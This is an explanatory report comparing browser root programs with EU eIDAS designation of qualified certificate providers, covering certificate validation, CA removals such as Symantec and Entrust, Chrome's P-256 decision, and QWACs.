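# Government-designated trust authorities and browser root programs: the eIDAS Article 45 dispute and its lessons for certifying AI

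## How a browser decides which websites to trust

A web browser relies on other organisations, called certificate authorities (CAs), to confirm which website it has reached. CAs can be companies, governments or non-profit bodies, and most people who depend on them could not name one. A CA checks each applicant and then issues a certificate, a signed file that binds a website's name, and sometimes its owner's identity, to a cryptographic key. Since 2021, browser makers and the European Union have disputed who should choose the CAs that browsers rely on.

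Browser and operating system makers have long chosen which certificate authorities their software accepts. Article 45 of the EU's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identification and trust services, now limits that choice by requiring browsers to recognise certificates from providers that EU states approve. A similar question arises about who should certify AI systems and their auditors.

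### One visit to a bank's website

When a customer types in a bank's address, the browser opens a connection using TLS, the protocol behind "https", which encrypts the traffic. Encryption alone would not protect a customer who had connected to an impostor, so the bank's server sends its certificate at the start. The certificate contains the bank's domain name and public key, the name of the CA that issued it, a serial number, and the first and last dates on which it is valid. The server proves that it holds the matching private key, which only the bank should have, by signing part of the opening exchange.

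The browser then has to establish that the certificate is genuine. A CA rarely signs website certificates with its most important key, the root key. It signs a certificate for an intermediate CA, which signs the bank's. The browser works back up this chain:

1. It checks the signature on the bank's certificate against the intermediate CA's public key.
2. It checks the signature on the intermediate CA's certificate against the root CA's public key.
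3. It looks for the root CA in its root store, the list of trust anchors that ships with the browser or operating system. A trust anchor is a key that software accepts without further proof and from which it derives trust in other keys.

A root certificate carries only its own signature, and browsers trust it because a software maker put it on a list of trusted roots. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes this standard arrangement as one that places "unverifiable trust" in CAs. A CA is supposed to check that the name and key in a certificate belong together, but the signatures prove only that the CA made that statement, not that it did the check.

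The browser also checks that the name in the certificate matches the site's address and that today's date falls within the certificate's validity period. Google's Chrome also rejects weak keys, outdated algorithms, chains that pass through a blocked CA, and certificates issued for too long a period, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of Chromium, the open-source project behind it. If any test fails, the customer sees a warning page.

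A CA may revoke a certificate before it expires, because a thief has copied the private key or because the CA discovers that it botched the original check. Browsers then need a way to learn of the revocation. A browser could query the CA during each visit, but an attacker on the local network can block the query, and the query reveals to the CA which sites the user visits. The browser could download complete lists of revoked certificates, but some of these have come close to 100 megabytes. Chrome instead receives a selective list. By default, it blocks revoked CA certificates, as well as website certificates revoked for a compromised key or a withdrawn privilege. Website certificates revoked for other reasons may still work.

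Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compresses all certificate revocations into about 300 kilobytes of updates a day, which the browser stores and checks locally. Browser makers have also pushed to shorten the life of certificates, so that a bad one expires soon anyway. The maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026 and will reach 47 days by 2029, according to *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity*, a guide from DigiCert, a large CA.

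Signatures that can withstand quantum computers are bulky, so Google (2026) plans to replace the chain of signatures with compact proofs that a certificate belongs to a large batch. The browser would still need a list of CAs whose batches it accepts.

### Why the weakest authority matters

The browser does not check whether the bank has ever dealt with the CA at the top of the chain. Any CA in the root store can normally vouch for any domain. Even if the bank buys its certificate from a careful CA, a false certificate for the same domain from a careless CA in the same root store would pass the same signature checks. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) calls each trust anchor "a single point of widespread failure", since whoever controls one can impersonate nearly any site. Browser makers can limit which domains a CA may vouch for, as Mozilla does with a Turkish government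 CA, but such limits are the exception.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a root store contains 100 independent CAs, each with a one in a thousand chance of a serious failure in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. If one CA becomes careless and its chance of failure rises to one in ten, the total becomes 1 − (0.9 × 0.999^99), or about 18.5 per cent. That one CA nearly doubles the risk for every website, including those that never used it, and website owners cannot reduce the risk by choosing their own CA carefully. A false certificate does damage only when used by someone who can also intercept traffic between the customer and the bank, which is why the dispute over state-approved CAs is partly about surveillance.

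Certificate Transparency (CT) makes a false certificate hard to hide. CAs submit certificates to public logs, whose operators can add entries but cannot secretly remove them. The log returns a signed receipt. Chrome has required logging since 2018 and checks for these receipts before it accepts a certificate. Anyone can read the logs. Website owners watch for certificates in their own names, usually through automatic monitoring, because CAs issue tens of millions of certificates a day, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. Researchers and browser makers search the same logs for CAs that break the rules. An entry shows the domain, the CA, the dates and any company name in the certificate. It does not show whether the CA did its checks, so often only the domain's owner can tell that a certificate was never ordered. CT therefore exposes misissuance (issuing a certificate that breaks the rules, for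 example to someone who does not control the domain) after it has happened. Browser makers decide on any penalty and can distrust the CA, which means they stop accepting some or all of its certificates.

### What the authority has checked

A certificate tells the customer more when the CA has checked the applicant more thoroughly. For domain validation (DV), the applicant only has to show control of the domain, usually through an automatic test. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, issues DV certificates free of charge. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) puts DV at 95 per cent of the certificates in CT logs. Organisation validation (OV) adds basic vetting of the company. Extended validation (EV) requires the CA to verify that the applicant is a genuine legal entity with a physical existence, which costs more and can take days or weeks.

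The encryption is the same at each validation level, so a certificate with a company's name in it protects the customer's password in transit no better than a free one.

An EV certificate also states who runs the website. A fraudster who registers a look-alike domain can get a DV certificate without lying, because the fraudster does control that domain. CAs introduced EV in 2007 to help with this problem. The business paid for extra checks, and browsers showed its legal name beside the web address, often in green. Customers who landed on an imitation were supposed to notice that the name was missing and leave.

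### The rise and removal of the company name

Customers did not notice the company name. Small laboratory studies in the 2000s had already suggested this, including one that tested 27 people on an early version of Internet Explorer's indicator. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger test by researchers at Google. For two weeks in January 2019, they hid the company name from 1 per cent of users of Chrome's standard release and compared them with another 1 per cent for whom Chrome still displayed it. Each group numbered in the millions.

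Users without the name submitted forms on 43.49 per cent of visits to EV pages, against 43.45 per cent for users with it. They accepted Chrome's offer to fill in a saved credit card 55.9 per cent of the time, against 55.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor were the differences in downloads, time on the page or leaving the site. People opened the panel behind the name on 0.25 per cent of page loads, against 0.02 per cent when the name was gone, but few did anything once the panel was open.

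Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment has limits. It imitated an attack in which the fake site is a perfect copy except for the missing name. On a clumsier fake, a missing name might lead someone to check the address and catch the fraud. Users who were not shown the name also visited one of the twenty most-visited EV sites less often, about 14 times each against 19, a small effect that remained significant after statistical correction. And Google was testing a feature that did not fit its plans for a plainer address bar. Still, removing the name changed almost nothing about what millions of people did with their card details, so the name is a poor defence against fraud.

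A demonstration in 2017 had raised a different doubt, about whether the name would help even those who read it. The security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky, although the well-known payments firm of that name is a Delaware company. He then obtained an EV certificate for the Kentucky company from Comodo, a large CA. This took him less than an hour and cost about $177, according to an account quoted in Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018). The 
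problem was worse in Safari, which then showed the company name in place of the web address, so an attacker would not even have needed a convincing domain, as Willison (2017) noted.

The guidelines allowed such a certificate, as DigiCert (2018), which sold EV certificates itself, conceded. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018) recounts that Comodo revoked it in March 2018, then decided that this was a mistake, apologised and offered a replacement. The certificate was accurate but could still mislead, because two companies in different jurisdictions can have the same name.

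Showing a country code beside a company's name seems to do little to make users suspicious of a site. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or HSBC with the correct country code, a wrong one (Mexico, Russia or Brazil) or none. People felt equally comfortable logging in whichever they saw, and no more than 8 per cent in any group remarked on an odd code. One person who noticed the code still trusted the page, writing, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

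Apple dropped the company name from Safari's address bar in 2018. Chrome and Firefox moved it into a panel behind a click in the autumn of 2019. In Mozilla's *Intent to Ship*, Hofmann (2019) cited the colliding company names and complained that 18 months had passed without a fix. Chromium's developers acknowledged that no single study proved the indicator useless or beyond repair, but judged that the research as a whole weighed against displaying it so prominently. Sectigo, formerly Comodo's certificate business, sold EV certificates and objected in *Mozilla's Announced Decision to Remove the Extended Validation UI Indicator* that the change would harm security.

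The evidence is strong against passive badges that people must notice are missing, but weaker against identity information in general. A study of 40 people found that a redesigned indicator was easier to understand, but did not test it against the attacks that matter here. Thompson and colleagues favoured active warnings on suspicious sites over another badge. The EU has kept the older idea with its qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC), which names the legal or natural person behind a website. According to *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026), the requirement that browsers display this identity copies the EV design and relies on government certification.

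### Who keeps the root stores

The four most important root stores are Apple's for its devices, Microsoft's for Windows, Mozilla's for Firefox and Google's for Chrome. Each company has a root program, the rules and staff that decide which certificate authorities (CAs) its store includes. CAs and browser makers also write common standards in the CA/Browser Forum, but the forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* bind CAs only once software makers adopt and enforce them. Google reserves the right to add or remove roots "as it deems appropriate at its sole discretion", and a change usually reaches users' browsers within a day without any action by them.

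Google's root store is recent. Chrome used to rely mostly on the operating system's list of trusted authorities, but it switched to Google's store by default on Windows and macOS with version 108. Apple's policies prevent Chrome from using Google's store on iPhones.

Many other software makers copy an existing list. Ma and colleagues traced the root stores behind 154 of the 200 most common types of web client in 2021, before Chrome's switch, and found that nearly all derived from Apple's, Microsoft's or Mozilla's. Android, the main Linux distributions and the programming platform NodeJS all drew on Mozilla's. Some copies lagged almost two years behind the original. Mozilla can distrust a CA in part, but the copies could only trust a CA fully or not at all. As a result, Debian and Ubuntu ended up once again trusting some roots of Symantec, a CA that Mozilla had partly distrusted. The original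 lists also differ. For example, Microsoft accepted several government-run CAs that Mozilla had turned down.

European websites depend heavily on choices that American organisations make. For *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization*, Azevedo, Scheid and colleagues (2025) collected the certificates of popular sites in February 2025 and found that US-based CAs had issued 75.9 per cent of the certificates for EU domains. Let's Encrypt alone accounted for about two in five. American organisations also own all four main root stores.

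After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western sanctions led CAs to revoke many certificates for Russian sites, and the Russian government began issuing certificates from its own CA. Chrome and Firefox do not recognise that CA, so Russians who want to use sites that rely on it have had to switch to other browsers.

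## How browser makers admit, monitor and remove certificate authorities

A CA that wants every browser to accept its certificates has to satisfy several root programs, each of which makes its own decision. CAs file their certificates, policies and audit reports in a shared database, the Common CA Database (CCADB), which the big browser makers read. The CCADB has its own policy, but CAs have to follow it only "when required by a Root Store Operator policy", and a root program may disable the roots of a CA that ignores it. Most rules in this system likewise depend on root programs for enforcement, even when others write them.

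### Applying for a place

Google's *Apply for Inclusion* lists the steps for Chrome. The CA gets an account in the CCADB, adds its root certificate, fills in records on its ownership, audits, policy documents and test websites, and files a formal request, which Chrome's staff review. A CA that meets the written requirements can apply but is not guaranteed admission, because Google also considers whether the CA's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of including it. Almost any CA can issue certificates for any domain, so a CA that would serve a few hundred websites exposes users to much the same danger as a large one, for far less benefit.

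Mozilla does more of this in public. The CA supplies its data, and Mozilla's staff verify it and read the CA's policy documents. Anyone may then question the applicant during a six-week discussion on a public mailing list, and rival CAs and independent researchers do so. If no serious problems emerge, Mozilla announces that it intends to approve the application, waits a week for last objections, and adds the root to a later release of the software library that Firefox uses. The stages before the public discussion can be slow, and *June 2025 Mozilla News* (Wilson, 2025) made shortening them a goal.

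When Google set up its own root program, it joined Mozilla's discussions instead of starting rival ones. Google told Mozilla's mailing list that it expected CAs in Chrome to undergo public review and publish incident reports, and that it did not want to fragment a specialist community.

Mozilla also wants to know what happened to a root key before the CA applied, because someone may have copied a key that went unaudited. *CAB Forum October 2020 Mozilla Update* (Wilson, 2020) therefore proposed "cradle-to-grave" audits, in which an auditor watches the CA generate the key and yearly audits follow without a gap until the CA destroys every copy or Mozilla stops trusting the key. Mozilla adopted the idea the next year and has since extended it to "parked" keys, which a CA has generated but not yet used in a certificate. CAs must now list these keys in their audit reports. Mozilla (2025) also requires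 the operator of a new root to run a public test website that automatically replaces its certificate at least every 30 days. This matters because a CA will hesitate to revoke certificates quickly if its customers replace them by hand.

### What the auditors check

CAs choose between two audit schemes. WebTrust comes from the accounting profession, and accountancy firms carry out its audits. The other uses standards from ETSI, a European standards organisation, and its auditors are accredited conformity assessment bodies, the same kind the EU relies on for its qualified providers. Under either scheme, the auditor compares what the CA did, usually over the previous year, with the industry's rules and the CA's own practice statement, a public document describing how it operates.

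The CA chooses and pays its auditor. Auditors work from samples and records, so they can miss a batch of bad certificates that an outsider later finds in the CT logs. They also depend on the CA's practice statement, and a vague one gives them little to test. Mozilla addressed this weakness in version 3.1 of its root store policy, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Practice statements must now be explicit, bounded and detailed enough for someone to judge compliance, and CAs have until July 2027 to meet the most detailed requirements, according to Mozilla's *CA/Root Store Policy Archive*. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) presents the change as a way to let outsiders understand how a CA designs and runs its systems. The same version spells out what a CA must do when its ownership changes or someone else takes control of a root key, since an audit of past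 operations cannot show who will own the CA in the future.

### Who writes the rules

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body, sets Baseline Requirements for how a CA must check that an applicant controls a domain, what a certificate may contain, and how fast the CA must revoke a bad one. The deadline for revocation is 24 hours in serious cases and five days in others. A change to the requirements passes only if two-thirds of the voting CAs and a majority of the voting browser makers support it.

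The forum cannot punish anyone, so the root programs handle enforcement. An archived version of Chrome's policy, in Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy Archive*, requires CAs in Chrome's store to follow the latest Requirements. If a CA does not, Google may remove its roots or limit which of its certificates Chrome accepts.

Browser makers can also act without the forum. In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 825 days to 398. Every browser maker that voted backed the change, about two-thirds of the voting CAs opposed it, and the ballot failed. A few months later Apple announced that from September 2020 its software would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days. CAs then had to follow the limit if they wanted their new certificates to work on iPhones. Other browser makers followed Apple, and the forum put the limit in the Baseline Requirements.

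Such decisions also affect people who don't use the browser. Some companies use public certificates to let their own servers identify themselves to one another. Chrome's root program, for reasons that concern the web, requires CAs to stop issuing public certificates that permit this use. DigiCert has told customers who need it after 1 March 2027 to move to other products.

### Reporting failures in public

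When a CA breaks a rule, it has to explain the failure in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker. It files a preliminary report within about three days and a full one within two weeks, covering the cause, a timeline, the affected certificates and the planned repairs. Anyone can post questions about the report, and some regular participants are skilled at questioning CAs.

Breaches of browser policy can be minor. In a 2026 report, the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional said it had found seven subordinate CA certificates whose permitted uses did not fit a clause of Chrome's policy. It searched all its unexpired subordinate CA certificates for others, identified the seven by their digital fingerprints, and stated that none of the CAs involved had issued a website certificate. The breach put no user in danger. In June 2022, Mozilla (2022) recorded incidents for four CAs only because they had answered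 a survey late.

A root program learns little from one late answer, but several years of reports on such small failures show whether a CA finds the causes of its mistakes and keeps its promises. Honest reporting does add somewhat to the case for removing a CA, but concealment is riskier. Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Considerations* lists grounds for refusal or removal that include lying, hiding the full extent of a problem and repeating a kind of misissuance that the CA had claimed to have fixed.

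### Four removals

Browsers dropped the Dutch CA DigiNotar in 2011 after an intruder issued false certificates in its name, and few people would dispute that decision. Removals are harder to judge when no victim has been identified.

WoSign, a Chinese CA, lost its place in the root programs in 2016, largely because it had deceived them. It had backdated some certificates signed with SHA-1, an ageing algorithm, so that they appeared to predate a ban on signing with it. It had also quietly bought StartCom, an Israeli CA, and denied it when asked. Earlier, a flaw in its checks had let a user who controlled one address under GitHub's domain obtain a certificate for the whole domain. Volunteers and Mozilla's staff assembled the evidence in public from certificates, company records and WoSign's answers. Mozilla then stopped trusting new certificates from both CAs and stopped accepting audits from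 WoSign's auditor, the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young.

Symantec was a much bigger authority, with more than 30 per cent of valid certificates in early 2015 by Google's count. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found test certificates in the CT logs that Symantec should never have issued. They came from outside partners whom Symantec had allowed to approve certificates without proper supervision. Google argued that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec replied that only 127 had been wrongly issued and called Google's account exaggerated. The figures differed partly because Symantec counted certificates with a known error, while Google also counted those that had depended on unreliable checks. After months of public argument, Google softened its first plan but still withdrew trust from Symantec's entire system. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert. Mozilla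 postponed the last step in Firefox by about two months because more than 1 per cent of the million most popular sites had still not replaced their certificates.

Browser makers stopped trusting TrustCor, a small CA registered in Panama, in 2022, although nobody had shown that it misissued a certificate. Two academics, Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman, and a *Washington Post* investigation found that it shared corporate officers with Measurement Systems, a company that had paid app developers to include code that harvested users' data. They also found ties to a US firm that had sold interception equipment to governments. TrustCor denied wrongdoing, but its answers on the public mailing list did not settle the questions about its ownership. Mozilla decided that a company with close links to a distributor of malware should not hold a key that could be used to impersonate any website. A court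 would probably have required more evidence, but a root program that waits for proof of misuse may get it only after someone has intercepted traffic.

Entrust's 2024 case was about a long record of poor compliance. It had issued more than 26,000 EV certificates that lacked a required link. The defect was harmless, but the Baseline Requirements allowed five days for revocation, and Entrust at first declined to revoke the certificates. Critics went back through its older incident reports and found similar lapses and similar promises. Entrust offered a new improvement plan, which failed to persuade Google. Google's *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that the new commitments closely resembled earlier ones that had not produced results. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in 2025.

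Google gave similar reasons in 2025 when it distrusted Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock, citing "patterns of concerning behavior", as SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates* reported.

| CA, and the program whose dates follow | Announcement | Cut-off for new certificates | Older certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoSign (Mozilla) | 24 October 2016 | 21 October 2016 | Accepted at first, rejected later |
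| Symantec (Chrome) | Late July 2017 | 1 December 2017 | Rejected in two steps, April and October 2018 |
| TrustCor (Mozilla) | 30 November 2022 | 30 November 2022 | Accepted until expiry |
| Entrust (Chrome) | 27 June 2024 | 11 November 2024 | Accepted until expiry |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock (Chrome) | 30 May 2025 | 31 July 2025 | Accepted until expiry |

Notice periods seem to have depended roughly on why a CA was removed and how many customers it had. WoSign and TrustCor, whose honesty or connections were in doubt, got no notice, because a warning would have let them issue a stock of certificates before the deadline. CAs that were merely incompetent got months, and Symantec's many customers had more than a year.

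A cut-off date also needs a timestamp that the CA cannot change. A CA writes the issue date into each certificate itself, and WoSign had already falsified some, so Mozilla could only threaten total removal if it caught more backdating. By the time of Entrust's removal, Chrome could use the timestamps on receipts from CT logs, and a dishonest CA would need a log operator's help to backdate those. For Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, Google's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* exempts certificates whose earliest receipt dates from 31 July 2025 or before.

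None of this works when a key is stolen, because any certificate the thief issues with it is dangerous whatever its date. After a researcher reported that private keys belonging to eight subordinate CAs of eMudhra, an Indian CA, had been compromised, Google acted to protect Chrome and Android users from those subordinate CAs.

### The P-256 decision

Google also plans to use the same power against a type of key. Its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to stop trusting CA keys that use ECDSA P-256. ECDSA is a signing method based on elliptic curves. P-256 is one of the most common curves, and the larger P-384 is harder to attack. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on a P-256 CA key will see a full-page warning.

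The day before, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged a faster move to quantum-resistant cryptography, after AI companies disclosed findings that affect cryptography now in use. Neither the agency nor Google named the weakened algorithm, and Google referred only to "increased urgency". Several cryptographers suspect it is P-256. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, saw no sign that browser makers believe anyone can break it in practice today, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026).

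CAs had 102 days' notice that Chrome would block certificates with a P-256 CA from March. The change was not a response to misconduct by the CAs, and the Baseline Requirements permitted P-256 keys. Chrome's security team made the decision without a CA/Browser Forum ballot and contacted the CAs concerned. The block applies regardless of when a certificate was issued, so sites get no grace period. Google has also warned that more changes may follow, perhaps with less notice (Cornelißen, 2026, *Chrome sperrt ab März Zertifikate mit P-256-CA*).

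Cornelißen reports Chrome's own count of about 330 intermediate CAs and three roots, run by eight operators. Roughly a quarter of the valid certificates that Chrome trusts depend on them. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, independently checked this by downloading the CA certificates and reading their keys. Hurst found a similar number, 340 with P-256 keys, belonging to eight of the 43 CA owners in Chrome's program, and estimated from CT logs that about 23 per cent of unexpired certificates depend on them. More than half of the certificates issued in November contained P-256 keys of their own, but Chrome's rule does not currently apply to a website's own key.

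Few sites should break, because more than 99 per cent of the affected certificates expire before the deadline. The main danger is that automatic renewal may fetch a new certificate from the same P-256 CA, and site owners who get certificates through a hosting company may not know which CA they use. Most of the work therefore falls on the CAs, which need new intermediates and systems to issue from them.

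Google's own CA, Google Trust Services, has the most work to do. Hurst attributes 15.2 of the 23 percentage points to it, 5.8 to Sectigo, 2.0 to SSL.com and less than 0.1 to the other five owners combined. Let's Encrypt is unaffected. All nine of Google Trust Services' ECDSA intermediates use P-256, so it has no other ECDSA chain to switch to. CircleID's *Chrome Plans to End Trust in P-256 CA Keys in March 2027* reports that Google Trust Services is suspending ECDSA issuance while it sets up stronger intermediates, though its ECDSA roots already use P-384 and it still issues certificates of the older RSA type. Hurst, who founded Google Trust Services, defends the original choice because P-256 signatures are smaller and quicker to check, and because engineers expected a quantum computer to break P-256 and P-384 at about the same time.

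Microsoft followed on 4 December. It will stop trusting P-256 roots in Windows on 23 February 2027. Its Edge browser will show warnings from 15 March for any chain with a P-256 CA, including in web pages embedded in other programs, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Edge and WebView2 to Distrust P-256 CA Certificate Chains* (2026). Mozilla agreed on the direction but set no date. It wants to work out alternatives with the CAs first, and said it had no inside information about the discoveries.

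Mozilla's slower approach spares CAs some trouble but does little to protect site owners from Chrome's deadline, since hardly any site can accept Chrome users seeing a warning.

### Private power and its critics

Critics object that no legislature gave browser makers this authority. Google decides at its sole discretion, and the same people write the policy, investigate the breach and choose the penalty. Removal ends a line of business for a company like Entrust, and a removed CA has no independent body to appeal to. It can sue, but it would need to show a breach of contract or competition law, because no statute says when a root program may remove a CA.

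There are very few root programs, and nearly all are American. Mozilla warns companies that copy its root store that they inherit choices it made with its own software in mind. Even Zotrus, whose browser supports China's SM2 signature algorithm and whose rules give weight to Chinese licences, relies on the big four programs. Zotrus (2022) may still consider a CA without those licences if it has a WebTrust audit and a root in Microsoft's, Mozilla's, Google's or Apple's program.

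American law affects who can apply. Mozilla can refuse a CA that cannot sign a contract with a US-based company, or one that operates in a region where the CCADB is unavailable under the export terms of Salesforce, the US company whose software runs it. A competent CA in a sanctioned country could therefore be turned away regardless of its audit results.

Google's position is the most awkward, because it runs both the dominant browser and one of the largest CAs. It launched Google Trust Services in January 2017, two months before it proposed action against Symantec, then a leading competitor. The evidence against Symantec was public and strong, and Mozilla, which owns no CA, reached much the same conclusion, though Mozilla has long earned most of its income from a search deal with Google. The P-256 rule is also evidence against favouritism, since it hurts Google's CA more than any other.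 But the conflict of interest remains, because rivals still have to trust that Google doesn't warn its own CA earlier or judge its incident reports more leniently.

Root programs have several answers to their critics. They publish their policies and argue many of their cases on open lists such as Mozilla's *dev-security-policy*, where a CA can respond to accusations. Google commits to considering the wider context of an incident before it removes a CA, and it sometimes revises its plans after objections, as it did with its first plan for Symantec. Mistakes in either direction also hurt browser makers, because users may lose money to impostors or switch browsers when too many sites stop working. Perhaps their best argument is the need for speed, since an appeal that delayed a removal for a year would leave users exposed to the CA for that year.

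These answers work better for some decisions than others. WoSign, Symantec and Entrust lost, but they could read the evidence against them and dispute it in public, which is more openness than many public regulators offer. TrustCor had less direct evidence to dispute, since the case rested on inferences from company records. For P-256, neither the CAs nor the public have seen the discovery behind the deadline. There may be good reasons to keep it secret, since publishing a weakness also helps attackers. But the main defence of the browser makers' power is that outsiders can check how they use it, and here outsiders can check only that most of the burden falls on Google's own CA.

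## How EU states designate qualified certificate providers

In the EU, public authorities decide which certificate providers to trust, as Google and Mozilla do for their root stores, and the law sets out the steps. To issue QWACs, an organisation must first become a qualified trust service provider (QTSP) under the eIDAS regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), which legislators revised heavily in 2024.

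Many QTSPs are public bodies or professional associations. Airbus' *Trusted List* (2025), a copy of Spain's official list in a tool for checking electronic signatures, includes the national police, the royal mint, the lawyers' council and the land registrars' association as well as private firms. The entries mainly concern signatures and timestamps, not websites.

### From the auditor to the trusted list

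Designation starts with an auditor, which EU law calls a conformity assessment body. A national accreditation body first checks that the auditor is competent. In Italy, for example, Accredia accredited the auditor CSQA (2021) to certify trust services under an ISO standard for certifiers and an ETSI standard for auditors. States report the names of accredited auditors to the European Commission, which publishes them.

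A would-be QTSP hires and pays one of these assessors to check it against the eIDAS regulation and the EU's cybersecurity rules. It sends the resulting report to the supervisory body its home state has designated. The supervisor makes its own check and asks the national cybersecurity authority for an opinion. The supervisor should decide within three months, but may take longer if it explains why and sets a new date. If satisfied, it grants qualified status to the provider and each approved service. The provider may start the service only once the status appears in the state's trusted list.

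The Hungarian company Microsec went through these steps soon after the system began. Its e-Szignó Certificate Authority notified Hungary's media and communications regulator on 1 July 2016. TÜViT, a German assessor, carried out the audit, and the regulator put the service on the Hungarian trusted list on 20 December.

Each state signs its trusted list electronically and publishes it in a form that software can read. The Commission publishes its own signed list, which gives the location of every national list and the certificates that authenticate them. A program that trusts the Commission's list can therefore find every qualified provider in the EU, much as a browser relies on its root store. The national lists also record past changes in each service's status. Spain's list shows when the supervisor granted or withdrew that status, in some cases going back to 2004, but doesn't give the reasons.

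A provider that qualifies in one state can sell its services in all the others, and those states may not restrict it on grounds that the regulation covers. Supervisors therefore have the same weakest-link problem as root stores, because a careless supervisor in one country can approve providers for the whole EU. Supervisors elsewhere can ask the home supervisor to inspect a provider or take action, but the home supervisor may refuse a request that it considers disproportionate or outside its powers.

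### Who can withdraw the status

Only the supervisory body responsible for a provider can withdraw its qualified status, not the Commission, another state or a browser maker. But the supervisor must investigate concerns that a browser maker formally raises.

When a provider breaks a requirement, the supervisor orders it to fix the problem, usually by a deadline. If the provider does not, the supervisor withdraws qualified status where the "extent, duration and consequences" of the failure justify it. Cybersecurity and data protection authorities can also report that a provider has breached the rules they enforce, and the supervisor then applies the same test. The supervisor can withdraw qualified status from one service without affecting the provider's others.

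An accredited assessor must audit each qualified trust service provider at least every 24 months, at the provider's expense. The provider must send the report to the supervisor within three working days of receiving it. It must also give the supervisor a month's notice of a planned audit, so that the supervisor can send an observer. The supervisor can order another audit at any time and make the provider pay for it.

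The supervisor may have to judge another part of its own state. For example, HUNGUARD's *Tanúsítvány Karbantartási Jegyzőkönyv* (2026) confirmed the certification of NISZ, the Hungarian state's IT company, for issuing qualified signature and seal certificates. An outside assessor provides some protection, but the supervisor still decides the provider's status. The regulation requires states to equip the supervisors of digital identity wallets, the EU's planned identity apps, to work in an "independent manner". The matching sentence on supervisors of trust services requires powers and resources but does not mention independence.

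### What a QWAC attests

A QWAC must state that it is a qualified certificate and identify the QTSP that issued it and the QTSP's home state. It must give the website's domain name and the name of the person or organisation behind the site, with at least a city and state. A company's certificate must also include its registration number, if it has one. Two companies that share a name, like the two Stripes, would have different numbers, but a visitor would have to know which number to expect. A private individual may use a pseudonym if the certificate marks it as one.

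The provider must verify the applicant's identity before issuing the certificate. It can rely on a digital identity wallet or another highly secure electronic ID, an existing qualified signature or seal, or an in-person meeting. It may also use another method that gives a high level of confidence, if an assessor has confirmed that it does. Providers that qualified before 20 May 2024 had until 21 May 2026 to submit an assessment showing that their checks met the revised rules.

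The industry standards behind QWACs allow several levels of vetting. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*, a study of the QWAC dispute by Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues, reports that the strictest profile resembles extended validation (EV), while vetting under the weakest, QNCP-w-gen, can count as weaker than ordinary organisation validation. The researchers knew of no official guidance on how browsers should display QWACs or whether they should distinguish between profiles. A visitor who learned only that a certificate was "qualified" could not tell which level of vetting it had received.

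QWACs differ most from ordinary certificates in who pays when the checks fail. Suppose a QTSP issues a QWAC in a bank's name to a fraudster, and a customer loses money. If the customer shows that the loss resulted from a breach of the regulation, the law presumes that the QTSP acted intentionally or negligently unless it proves otherwise. Against a non-qualified provider, the customer would have to prove intent or negligence. The QTSP must also have enough money or insurance to pay. States must set the maximum fine for a company that breaks the rules at no less than €5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

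A QTSP is not liable, however, for uses that exceed restrictions it announced in advance and that third parties can recognise. It also does not breach the regulation merely by issuing an accurate certificate to a company whose real name misleads people.

### Why the web hardly used them

QWACs have existed in law since 2014, but few websites adopted them. The original regulation defined what a QWAC had to contain without obliging browsers to recognise it or display the owner's identity. A site that used a QWAC to secure its connections needed one from a CA in the browsers' root stores, or visitors would see a warning. Browsers treated such a QWAC much like any other certificate, especially after they stopped showing the company name in the address bar. Website owners had little reason to pay for identity checks that visitors would not notice.

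The main exception was payments, where an EU law known as PSD2 lets licensed firms access customers' bank accounts with their consent. The firms identify themselves to the banks with qualified certificates. When a budgeting app's server connects to a bank's server, it can present a QWAC, and the bank can check the issuer against the trusted lists. No browser is involved, so browser root programs don't affect whether the bank accepts the certificate. Outside finance, Dikshit and colleagues found little use of QWACs except on a few of the servers that connect national electronic ID systems across borders.

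The use of QWACs in payments shows that they can work where the receiving party is legally required to know who is connecting and writes software to check. It provides little evidence about whether people would benefit from seeing the same identity in a browser.

### The two systems compared

| | Qualified status under eIDAS | Browser root programs |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | At least every 24 months | Every year, without gaps |
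| Audit results | Go to the supervisor, with no general duty to publish | Go into a shared public database |
| Incidents | Significant ones, within 24 hours, to the supervisor and the people affected | Any breach of the rules, within about three days, on a public tracker |
| Removal | Normally after a failure to fix the problem, with no fixed timetable | At the program's discretion, with notice that ranges from none to more than a year |
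| Appeal | National courts | No independent appeal body |
| Liability | Presumed fault, compensation and fines | Loss of trust, but no compensation from the program |

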